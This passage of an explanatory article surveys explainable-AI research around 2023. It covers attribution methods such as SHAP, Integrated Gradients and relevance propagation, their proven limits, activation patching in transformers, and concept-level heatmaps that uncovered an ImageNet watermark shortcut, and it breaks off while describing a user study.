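# Explainable AI around 2023: What Was Learned About Deep Neural Networks and What Could Not Be Explained

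## What it means to explain a neural network's decision

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable to people. The aim is older than deep neural networks, which now cause most of the difficulty. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis, and a doctor could follow the list because people had written the rules by hand. A deep neural network contains no such rules. It learns its behaviour from examples, and training produces a very large collection of numbers that nobody chose individually.

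*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, gives several reasons for examining the inside of a neural network. A network can do well on its test set and still have learned something unwanted. Its faults are hard to repair when nobody knows where they arise. After a failure, someone has to establish who was responsible.

### How a network turns an input into an output

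A neural network takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. Each number or item on the input side is an input feature: the brightness of a pixel, a blood pressure reading, a word. The basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function g:

a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. A common choice of g replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer form a vector that is the input to the next. "Deep" means having many layers. The last layer gives every possible output ("dog", "cat") a score, or logit, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities.

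Training adjusts a network's weights using gradients. A gradient measures how much one quantity changes when another changes very slightly. The training program computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to each weight, shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Gradients are also used to explain a network's decisions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of methods for image networks, describes the earliest gradient-based technique, which computes the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel and displays the results over the picture as a heatmap.

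Heatmaps are based on the logic of linear models, which are easy to explain. In the model y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + … + kₙxₙ, the sign and size of each coefficient give the direction and strength of that input feature's influence. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that even this reading fails when input features are correlated, as body weight and waist measurement are, because the coefficients no longer isolate each feature's contribution. Deep networks are harder to explain because many non-linear steps lie between a pixel and the score. No single coefficient belongs to the pixel, and the gradient is only a linear approximation that holds close to the input being explained.

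Language models mostly use a design called the transformer, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out component by component. The model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each position in the text. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Every layer updates it twice, by addition:

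x ← x + output of the attention heads  
x ← x + output of the feedforward block

An attention head moves information between positions. To update a position, it computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, forms a weighted sum of their transformed vectors, and adds the result to the position's running vector. The feedforward block, which holds the neurons, works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final position's vector into logits, one for each possible next token.

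Since every component only adds to the stream, the logit for "Rome" is a sum of direct contributions from each attention head, each feedforward block and the starting vector. This sum helps explain the output, but it leaves out indirect effects. A head in an early layer may contribute nothing directly to the logit and still affect it strongly, because a later head uses its output.

### Why the weights do not explain the decision

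Anyone with the weights can recompute every activation exactly, so none of the computation is hidden. Yet *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

One reason is that the features a deep network learns have no labels. In older image systems, engineers chose which features to measure, such as edges or colour histograms, but a deep network finds its own. Many of the weights are also unnecessary. Räuker and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed all but a very small fraction of a network's weights with little or no loss of performance, sometimes after retraining.

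Ferrando and colleagues use algebra to show that individual weights in a linear network have no meaning of their own. A two-layer network without the non-linear function outputs xW₁W₂. Rotating the first layer by a matrix O and undoing the rotation in the second gives xW₁OO⁻¹W₂, which equals the original output for every input. The two networks behave identically although their weights differ. A non-linear function that acts on each neuron separately rules out such rotations, which made it reasonable to look for meaning in single neurons. Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

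An explanation therefore has to do something that the full record of the calculation cannot. Sharkey and colleagues set a practical standard by which understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it better.

### Inputs, computations and stated reasons

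Image networks sometimes identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, an example that Sharkey and colleagues take from earlier research. Someone who asks why such a network labeled a photograph "fish" may want to know which parts of the input mattered. The answer is then an attribution, a set of scores for how much each input feature contributed to the output, usually shown as a heatmap when the input is a photograph. A good heatmap of this photograph would highlight the angler's hand. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are well-known methods for computing such scores.

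It would not explain how the network used the hand. Some neurons may respond to the shape of fingers or the colour of skin, and their signal has to combine with others before it raises the logit for "fish". Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out this computation from the weights and activations.

If the system also produces text, a user can ask it for a reason or read its chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Räuker and colleagues acknowledge that asking a person what they are thinking generally works much better than studying their brain. But a language model's stated reason is another output of the same network, and nothing guarantees that it describes the calculation that produced the answer. Asked about the photograph, the system might write that the animal has fins and scales, which is a good reason to call it a fish but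 may have had little to do with how the network produced the label.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the usual definitions of plausible and faithful explanations in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the process that led to the output. It can have either property without the other. They describe a system with an added component that was trained on example explanations to write justifications. The component will produce convincing text, but that text is not guaranteed to match what the rest of the system computed. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation shows how the model reached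 the prediction.

Language models may lean towards plausibility because of how developers train them. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human ratings of answers could make models' explanations of themselves less faithful. This is a conjecture, but a reasonable one, because raters can judge whether an explanation reads well but cannot see the model's activations.

Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a measure of faithfulness, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and would not need one. They also think researchers should ask how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. An explanation simpler than the network loses information, so on some inputs it will depart from what the network does, and a critic can always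 find a counterexample.

The phrase "reasoning process" remains awkward. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rest on assumptions that their users seldom state, including that two models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way. Taken literally, this is hard to accept, because a program that adds numbers and a table that stores every sum give the same answers by different means. Matching outputs are therefore weak evidence about computation. The field has not settled on a better measure since. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still says that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, with results that can vary across tasks and models.

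Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single decision, such as the label given to one photograph, while a global explanation describes how the network behaves across many inputs. Sharkey and colleagues trace much of the work on attribution to the local question, and mechanistic interpretability to the broader question of how a model solves a whole class of problems. Correct local explanations do not add up to a global one. Even if a hundred heatmaps highlight fins, the network may rely on fingers in the next picture.

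### Ablation and activation patching

Watching activations shows which of them accompany an output. To find out which of them produce it, researchers change something inside the network and run it again. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use a pair of prompts like this:

The Colosseum is in → Rome  
The Louvre is in → Paris

In an ablation, the experimenter runs the first prompt and removes a component's contribution by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many texts. If the logit for "Rome" drops, the component mattered, but it is not clear why. The activations also carry the information that the text is in English and states a fact about a location, and damage to any of this information could lower the logit.

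Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's activations with the saved ones. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, the component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Both prompts are in English and have the same sentence form, so language and form cannot account for the change. For the same reason, patching between these prompts cannot reveal components that handle what the prompts share, such as the requirement that the answer be a place.

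What a patch shows depends on its direction. Putting Louvre activations into the Colosseum run shows what is necessary for the answer "Rome", while putting Colosseum activations into the Louvre run shows what is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that depends on A and B. If C needs both, breaking either one destroys the behaviour, and restoring only one does nothing. If C needs just one of them, restoring either is enough, and breaking only one has no effect.

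Redundancy of this kind occurs in real transformers. Researchers have found backup attention heads that take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones, and in one study the backup made up for about 70 percent of the lost contribution. A small effect from disabling a component is therefore weak evidence that it is unimportant. Zeroing activations can also put the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

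Results also depend on seemingly minor technical choices. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared ways of altering the prompt and of measuring the effect, and found that they can give different results. For example, measuring the change in an answer's probability can miss components that make the correct answer less likely. A patching result also applies only to the kind of prompt used in the experiment.

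### Three tests of an explanation

Three tests, taken together, give a fair idea of what an explanation is worth.

The prediction test measures whether an explanation lets someone predict the network's behaviour on new inputs. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) describes two versions that go back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In forward simulation, people receive an input and must predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they must say what change to a given input would change the output. People can often guess an accurate network's output because they know the right answer themselves, so their score must be compared with that of a group that doesn't see the explanation. Predicting the network's errors is a harder and more informative test, because common sense helps less.

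The intervention test checks whether the network responds to a change as the explanation predicts. In a simple example from Räuker and colleagues, if a neuron in an image classifier detects dogs, then ablating it should make the classifier worse at recognizing them. Sharkey and colleagues cite a more demanding example, in which researchers who believed they understood a group of curve-detecting neurons replaced parts of the network with simple handmade substitutes. To pass this test, an explanation has to be right about the inside of the network, so the test would distinguish the adding program from the table of sums. But the test can also make a correct explanation look wrong, as the backup heads show.

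The decision test measures whether the explanation helps a person decide better. For a diagnostic system, the overview *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) recommends having doctors make diagnoses with the system's help and comparing their performance with a reasonable baseline. This test comes closest to measuring what hospitals and courts want to know, but it is also the most expensive to run.

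An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg give a hypothetical example in which a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and so make better decisions, although the highlights are unrelated to how the model works. Conversely, a correct account of what one attention head does may be of no use to a doctor.

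### The field at the start of 2023

At the beginning of 2023, most practitioners knew explanations in the form of heatmaps and attribution scores. The main methods had been in use for more than five years, and there were already doubts about them. A 2018 study had found that some gradient-based methods produced maps that depended on neither the model nor the process that generated its data.

Mechanistic work was a much smaller enterprise. Räuker and colleagues, who surveyed the field at about that time, wrote that many of the successes in analysing circuits (subsets of a network's components that together carry out one task) involved toy models and took intensive effort by human experts. Researchers often tested new methods on small networks that performed simple tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits. Räuker and colleagues found it very unclear how accurately large language models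 explained their own decisions. They called interpretability research largely unproductive, and criticised researchers for showcasing their best cases and mistaking hypotheses for conclusions.

By 2024 researchers had applied one mechanistic method, the sparse autoencoder, to GPT-4, a model far larger than those on which the early circuit work succeeded. But a review from late 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box*, still judged mechanistic methods to be largely limited to small or simplified models and found no accepted metrics for whether their results are faithful, complete or useful.

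## Scoring the inputs: SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a proof of their limits

The simplest attribution method scores each input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input, which fails where the output is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature network whose output equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

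Other methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, avoid this problem by comparing the input with a baseline. The baseline can be a single reference input, such as a black image, or a whole distribution, such as the training data. In December 2022 four researchers posted a proof that both methods can be useless for some of the questions people most often use them to answer.

### Dividing the credit

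Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and collects the gradient along the way. The score of input feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

or, in words, the distance the feature travels times its average gradient on the journey. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero on the second. The average is ½, the distance is 2, and x gets a score of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 gradient computations to approximate the integral for a real network.

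The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it as a way of dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the n input features. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in a set S have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. With N for the set of all input features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

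Suppose we put the features in some order, switch them one by one from their baseline to their actual values, and record how much the output changes when we switch feature i. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders, which the factorials count.

Suppose a model predicts how many bicycles a workshop can finish from x₁ frames and x₂ pairs of wheels as min(x₁, x₂). The workshop has one frame and three pairs of wheels, and the baseline is an empty workshop. Then v(nothing) = 0, v(frame) = min(1, 0) = 0, v(wheels) = min(0, 3) = 0 and v(both) = 1. Whichever input is added first contributes 0 and the other contributes 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each input ½.

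Integrated Gradients divides the credit for the same bicycle differently. Along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 3), there are always fewer frames than wheels, so only the number of frames affects the output. The frame therefore gets a score of 1 and the wheels get 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same function and numbers, concede that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective.

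Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for most networks because the number of sets S doubles with every added input feature. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, estimates them from a sample of sets, usually with the training data as baseline. LIME, published a year earlier, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the network's output for each, fits a linear model to the results and uses that model's coefficients as the scores.

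### Completeness and linearity

Nobody has a list of correct attributions to check a method against, so researchers have argued from axioms, properties that any good method ought to have. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output:

Σᵢ φᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

If the baseline is a distribution, the average output over it replaces F(x′). According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this axiom gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. A score of 0.2 means that the input accounts for a change of 0.2 in the output.

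Sundararajan and colleagues define linearity to mean that if a model computes a·f₁ + b·f₂, its attributions should be a times those of f₁ plus b times those of f₂. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of an ensemble, in which several models vote with fixed weights. The impossibility proof uses a different version, which applies when a model is a sum of functions that each depend on one input feature. Each feature's score should then be what the method would give for that feature's function alone.

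SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness and linearity. Advocates have also used axioms to argue that one method is uniquely right. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that treats interchangeable input features alike. The Shapley value averages over many paths and meets the same axioms, so Integrated Gradients is unique only among single-path methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

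### The impossibility theorem

A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would have helped, and a hospital wants to know whether its X-ray classifier reacts to a watermark. Both questions are about how a model behaves near one input when a single feature changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), a preprint later published in PNAS, examines whether an attribution can answer these questions.

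The proof frames the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user sees only the attribution and must choose between two descriptions of the model near the input, for example "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". Specificity is the probability that the user accepts the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user chooses the second when it is true. Each is the lowest such probability across all models that fit the description. If the user ignores the attribution and guesses, specificity and sensitivity always add up to 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, while always choosing the second description gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1.

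The theorem needs two assumptions. One is that the input feature can vary continuously around its present value, while at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. A black image usually satisfies this, as does a single training example that is far enough away. The other assumption is that the class of possible models is rich enough. It must contain models that follow either description near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do. Under these assumptions, for every complete and linear attribution method and every rule for reading its scores,

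specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The user therefore has no guarantee of doing better than a random guess.

Four models with a single input feature x show why. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1.

| Model | Output for x below 0.5 | Output for x from 0.5 up | Attribution of x | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | 1 | +1 |
| B | 4x | 3 − 2x | 1 | −2 |
| C | −2x | 2x − 2 | 0 | +2 |
| D | 9x − 4 | x | 5 | +1 |

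Because there is only one input feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal F(1) − F(0). The attribution is 1 for both model A and model B, but a small increase in x raises A's output and lowers B's. For model C the attribution is 0, which a user would naturally take to mean that x does not matter, yet C's output changes twice as fast as x. Model D's attribution is five times A's, even though the two models are identical for x ≥ 0.5.

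The proof generalises this trick. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution, the function can be changed elsewhere so that its output at the baseline produces that attribution. The construction also works for models with many input features, because the model can ignore all but one, and linearity requires that feature's score to be the same as in the one-feature case. So for any two descriptions, there are two models, one fitting each, that have the same attribution, and no rule based only on the attribution can tell them apart.

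Any short summary of a complicated model will be the same for some models that differ. The new result is that these models can differ in exactly the respect the user asked about. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's measure of survival. Model C shows that this inference is invalid in general, though the study's conclusion may still be true.

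The theorem is about the worst case and does not show that the networks people train resemble model B. Bilodeau and colleagues also give one average-case result, for models of the form axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. Given a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution contradicts the slope at x = 1 between a quarter and half of the time. These models are random polynomials, not trained networks, so the practical importance of the theorem depends on experiments.

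### Tests on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables on wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone. The other three were standard collections of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one input feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction and recorded the output. From this they determined whether raising the feature increased the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They then checked how well the attributions predicted both.

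SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The choice of baseline visibly affected the results for Integrated Gradients, but the researchers saw no way to know in advance which baseline would suit a task. The plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better than chance on some of the tables, but no method did on images. The image result is less damning than it sounds, because each pixel counted as a separate feature, and few people need to know what happens when one pixel gets slightly brighter. The results for tables are harder to dismiss, since applicants do ask about things like income and credit history.

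As an alternative, the authors propose to skip the attribution and query the model. To find out whether the output depends on an input feature, pick n random values for it within a distance δ of its current value, run the model on each, and answer yes if any output moves by more than ε. Suppose the output can never change more than L times as fast as the feature. Then the test raises no false alarms and detects a real dependence with probability

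1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a 5 percent change in the feature and a 1 percent change in the output, the formula gives 92 percent after five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of input features tested together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 percent takes roughly 20,000 runs. The method also requires a value for L, which users of a large network rarely know.

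### Irrelevant inputs with high scores

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) criticise Shapley values on logical grounds. They look for sets of input features whose values guarantee the model's decision, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. A feature that belongs to no such set is irrelevant to the decision.

One of their examples has three yes-or-no input features. The model outputs x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ if x₁ = 0. For the input (1, 0, 1) it outputs 0, and the values of x₁ and x₂ guarantee this whatever x₃ is. The third feature is therefore irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 1/8.

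Huang and Marques-Silva then computed exact Shapley values for all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no features, at all 16 inputs. In about 62 percent of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. Individual decisions were affected less often. There were 105,184 such misrankings among 1,048,576 combinations of function and input, so at most about one combination in ten was affected. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) later proved that misranking can occur with any number of yes-or-no features.

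In one of the starkest cases, the function outputs 0 only for 0000, 0011 and 0101. At the input 0001, the first feature is irrelevant but scores −0.172, while the three relevant features score 0.120 each. A defender of Shapley values could answer that the negative score is correct. All three inputs that produce a 0 begin with 0, so a 1 in first place would have guaranteed an output of 1. A 0 there makes an output of 1 less likely across all possible inputs, and the Shapley value is an average across those inputs. It misleads only people who read it as a statement about what settled this particular decision, but many people do read it that way.

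SHAP also introduces error because it estimates the Shapley values. On tree models for six small datasets, Huang and Marques-Silva found that SHAP ranked the input features in the same order as the exact values in only 113 of 3,200 cases. A single swapped pair counts as a mismatch, but in more than 70 percent of cases, more than four pairs were in the wrong order.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said that different methods often gave them conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial under one method and against it under another.

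The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a classifier of news texts, any two methods usually put fewer than 10 percent of the eleven top-ranked words in the same position. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP scored whole patches of neighbouring pixels and ranked the patches similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of only 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored units may matter, but they used different methods for patches and single pixels, so the choice of methods could also explain the difference.

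The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For the linear model y = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), with a baseline of zero, the gradient ranks x₁ first, 2 to 1, while Integrated Gradients ranks x₂ first, 5 to 2. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change and Integrated Gradients measures each input's contribution relative to the baseline. In the tests on tabular data, the gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad and badly with Integrated Gradients, which is consistent with this explanation.

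Users often don't choose a method to suit their question. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would decide between them, 86 percent of the answers were either arbitrary rules, such as relying on a favourite method, or admissions of not knowing. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it, but methods that agree can still be the wrong ones for the question.

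### Heatmaps of randomised networks

A heatmap can also look right for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until no learned weights remained. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. A heatmap that depends on what the network has learned should change in both cases.

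The plain gradient passed both checks, as did GradCAM, which scores coarse regions of the picture using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained network. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores changed almost at once. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, so with a black baseline the picture remains visible in the heatmap even when the gradients are meaningless.

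Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test should not be used to rank methods. Pure noise gets an excellent score because two noisy heatmaps never resemble each other, and this favours gradients, which are noisy in deep networks. Randomising the top layers also leaves much of the network intact. Lower layers still respond to the same parts of the picture, and in some designs skip connections carry a layer's input past it unchanged, so a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same. In a different test, which blurs the highest-scoring regions and measures how far the class score falls, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation beat both the gradient and Integrated Gradients.

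Five of the six authors had helped introduce relevance propagation, so they were not neutral, but their argument about noise is mathematical and holds regardless. Their point about surviving layers has less force once every layer is random, and guided backpropagation failed even then. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model changes, and they recommend the check as a pass-or-fail test. But whether a method passes can depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built tasks in which they knew which object determined the label, and there both guided backpropagation and the gradient passed. Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the heatmaps of a new image classifier.

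### Correlated inputs

Correlation between input features, which already makes linear coefficients hard to interpret, creates a dilemma for Shapley values. To compute v(S), a method has to fill in the features outside S. If it fills them in independently of the features in S, the model may receive combinations that never occur, such as an adult's height with a toddler's weight. If it chooses values that fit the features in S, a feature the model doesn't use can get a large score just because it is correlated with one the model uses. Bilodeau and colleagues cite two papers from 2020 that demonstrate the second effect.

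Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when input features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking has no ties, which is unrelated to the completeness axiom. The core of the proof is that two equally accurate models may rank income and debt-to-income ratio in opposite orders, and no single ranking can match both. They report unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. Their remedy, DASH, averages SHAP scores over about 25 retrained models and reports ties.

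This May 2026 preprint is by three self-described independent researchers who are promoting their own method, and it contains at least one clear error about earlier work. It says Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and the theorem is about methods that do. The researchers also stress that a proof-checking program verified their results. Such a program confirms only that the theorems follow from the stated assumptions, and several of the numerical results assume that boosted decision trees are trained in a particular way.

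The central argument is sound but modest. A ranking that changes with retraining may describe each model correctly, but it misleads when someone treats it as a fact about borrowers, or about every model that could have been trained on the same data. The 68 percent figure should count as provisional until other researchers reproduce it.

### Where attributions are reliable

For a linear model with a single baseline input, the score SHAP estimates for input feature i is the same as its Integrated Gradients score, kᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where kᵢ is the feature's coefficient. Dividing the score by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the feature's value and its baseline, recovers the coefficient, which can be used to calculate the effect of changing the feature by any amount. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the local methods did well on some tabular datasets because the networks trained on them were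 fairly simple.

For other networks, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly separates input features that matter from those that hardly do, if the changes to the input are small enough. They may have to be tiny, and a 10 percent rise in a loan applicant's income may already be too large.

Complete methods are suited to dividing a difference in output among the input features. An insurer that has to explain why one customer's premium is higher than the average needs amounts that add up to the difference, and SHAP provides them, apart from estimation error. Where features interact, as frames and wheels do, the division depends partly on convention, and the insurer should say which convention it used. The customer cannot tell from these amounts what to change.

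Attributions can also suggest what to test. If a heatmap of the fish photograph highlights the angler's fingers, a researcher can quickly cover them and run the network again. A large drop in the score for "fish" would support the heatmap. However, a photograph with a grey patch is unlike anything in the training data, so it is worth trying several ways of removing the fingers.

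## From where to what: naming the concepts an image classifier uses

Suppose covering the angler's fingers does lower the score for "fish". The region mattered, but the heatmap does not show whether the network responded to skin colour, finger shape or something else.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a heatmap for a photograph that a classifier labels "Northern Flicker", a North American woodpecker. The heatmap highlights the bird's head, with its black eye and red stripe. Heatmaps for other birds almost always highlight the head or upper body too, so this one shows little that is specific to flickers. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) splits such a heatmap into several, one per concept, and adds example images that suggest what each concept is.

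Most image classifiers at the time were convolutional networks, which slide many small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of activations, or channel, with high values wherever its pattern occurs. A class activation map, one of the simpler heatmaps, is a weighted sum of the channels in the last convolutional layer:

M(p, q) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p, q)

Here Aₖ(p, q) is the activation of channel k at position (p, q). In the original version, wₖ is the network's weight from that channel to the class, which requires a particular kind of final layer. GradCAM instead uses the average gradient of the class score with respect to the channel, so it works with more network designs. It also sets negative totals to zero. One channel may respond to red patches and another to round eyes, but the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

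### Passing relevance backwards

CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from 2015. LRP starts from the logit of one class and works back through the layers to the pixels. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

The contribution zᵢⱼ is the activation of input i times the weight connecting it to unit j, and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to unit j. If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 1 and 2, the sum is 3, so the inputs receive relevance 2 and 4. The relevance of an input that feeds several units is the sum of what it receives from each.

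The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer, a property known as conservation. It resembles the completeness axiom, and neither guarantees a correct division, since giving each input 3 would also conserve relevance. The rule also becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 2.01 and −2, it divides the same relevance of 6 into 1,206 and −1,200. Implementations prevent this by adding a small number ε to the denominator, which loses a little relevance.

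### One heatmap per concept

Suppose the two inputs in the example belong to different channels, one responding to eyes (relevance 2) and the other to fur (relevance 4). Pixels A and B contributed equally to the fur unit, and pixels B and C contributed equally to the eye unit.

| Backward pass through | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both channels | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| fur only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
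| eyes only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ordinary LRP gives the first row. For each of the other two rows, CRP keeps the relevance of one channel in that layer, sets the rest to zero, and continues the backward pass. The result is a heatmap for one concept, and its total is the concept's share of the prediction.

For the flicker, the separate maps placed a "red spot" channel and a "black eyes" channel at the head and two "dots" channels on the torso. The dotted texture was the most relevant concept. The ordinary heatmap drew attention to the head instead, probably because the relevance of the dots is spread thinly over many pixels.

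The method can also trace how one concept depends on others by restricting several layers at once. In a picture of a bee-eater, a channel the researchers named "animal on branch" drew its relevance partly from channels in lower layers for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

Researchers choose these names by interpreting example images. They usually find the examples by searching a dataset for the images that activate a channel most. Achtibat and colleagues instead take the images in which the channel has the highest relevance for a given class, and crop them to the relevant part.

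The two criteria can give different results. Four channels all responded to buttons and keys, but their relevance depended on the class being evaluated. For "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the pattern was almost reversed. The fourth channel had little relevance to either class but was highly relevant to typewriter keyboards. Comparing only activations could have made all four look like duplicates.

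### Watermarks in pictures of safes

The researchers applied CRP to a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. In one photograph of a safe, the heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where the photograph had a watermark. The examples with the highest activation suggested that the channels involved responded to white strokes. The examples with the highest relevance were more specific and showed written characters.

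Searching in the other direction, from a channel to the classes that rely on it, showed that the shortcut was widespread. One of the watermark channels, number 361, also helped the network recognise whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers, because pictures in those classes carried similar watermarks. Many of these watermarks were faint enough for a person to miss easily.

Achtibat and colleagues then switched off the 20 most relevant channels in the watermark region, one after another. The watermark had helped the network recognise the safe but was not decisive. They advise against simply deleting channel 361, because the network also uses it legitimately for a puma's whiskers and for spider webs.

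### A test with 125 people

To find out whether the explanations help non-experts, the team trained two classifiers, only one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture. Every test picture had the border, so participants had to judge from an explanation whether it had influenced the prediction. The team recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and assigned 25 people to each of five methods.

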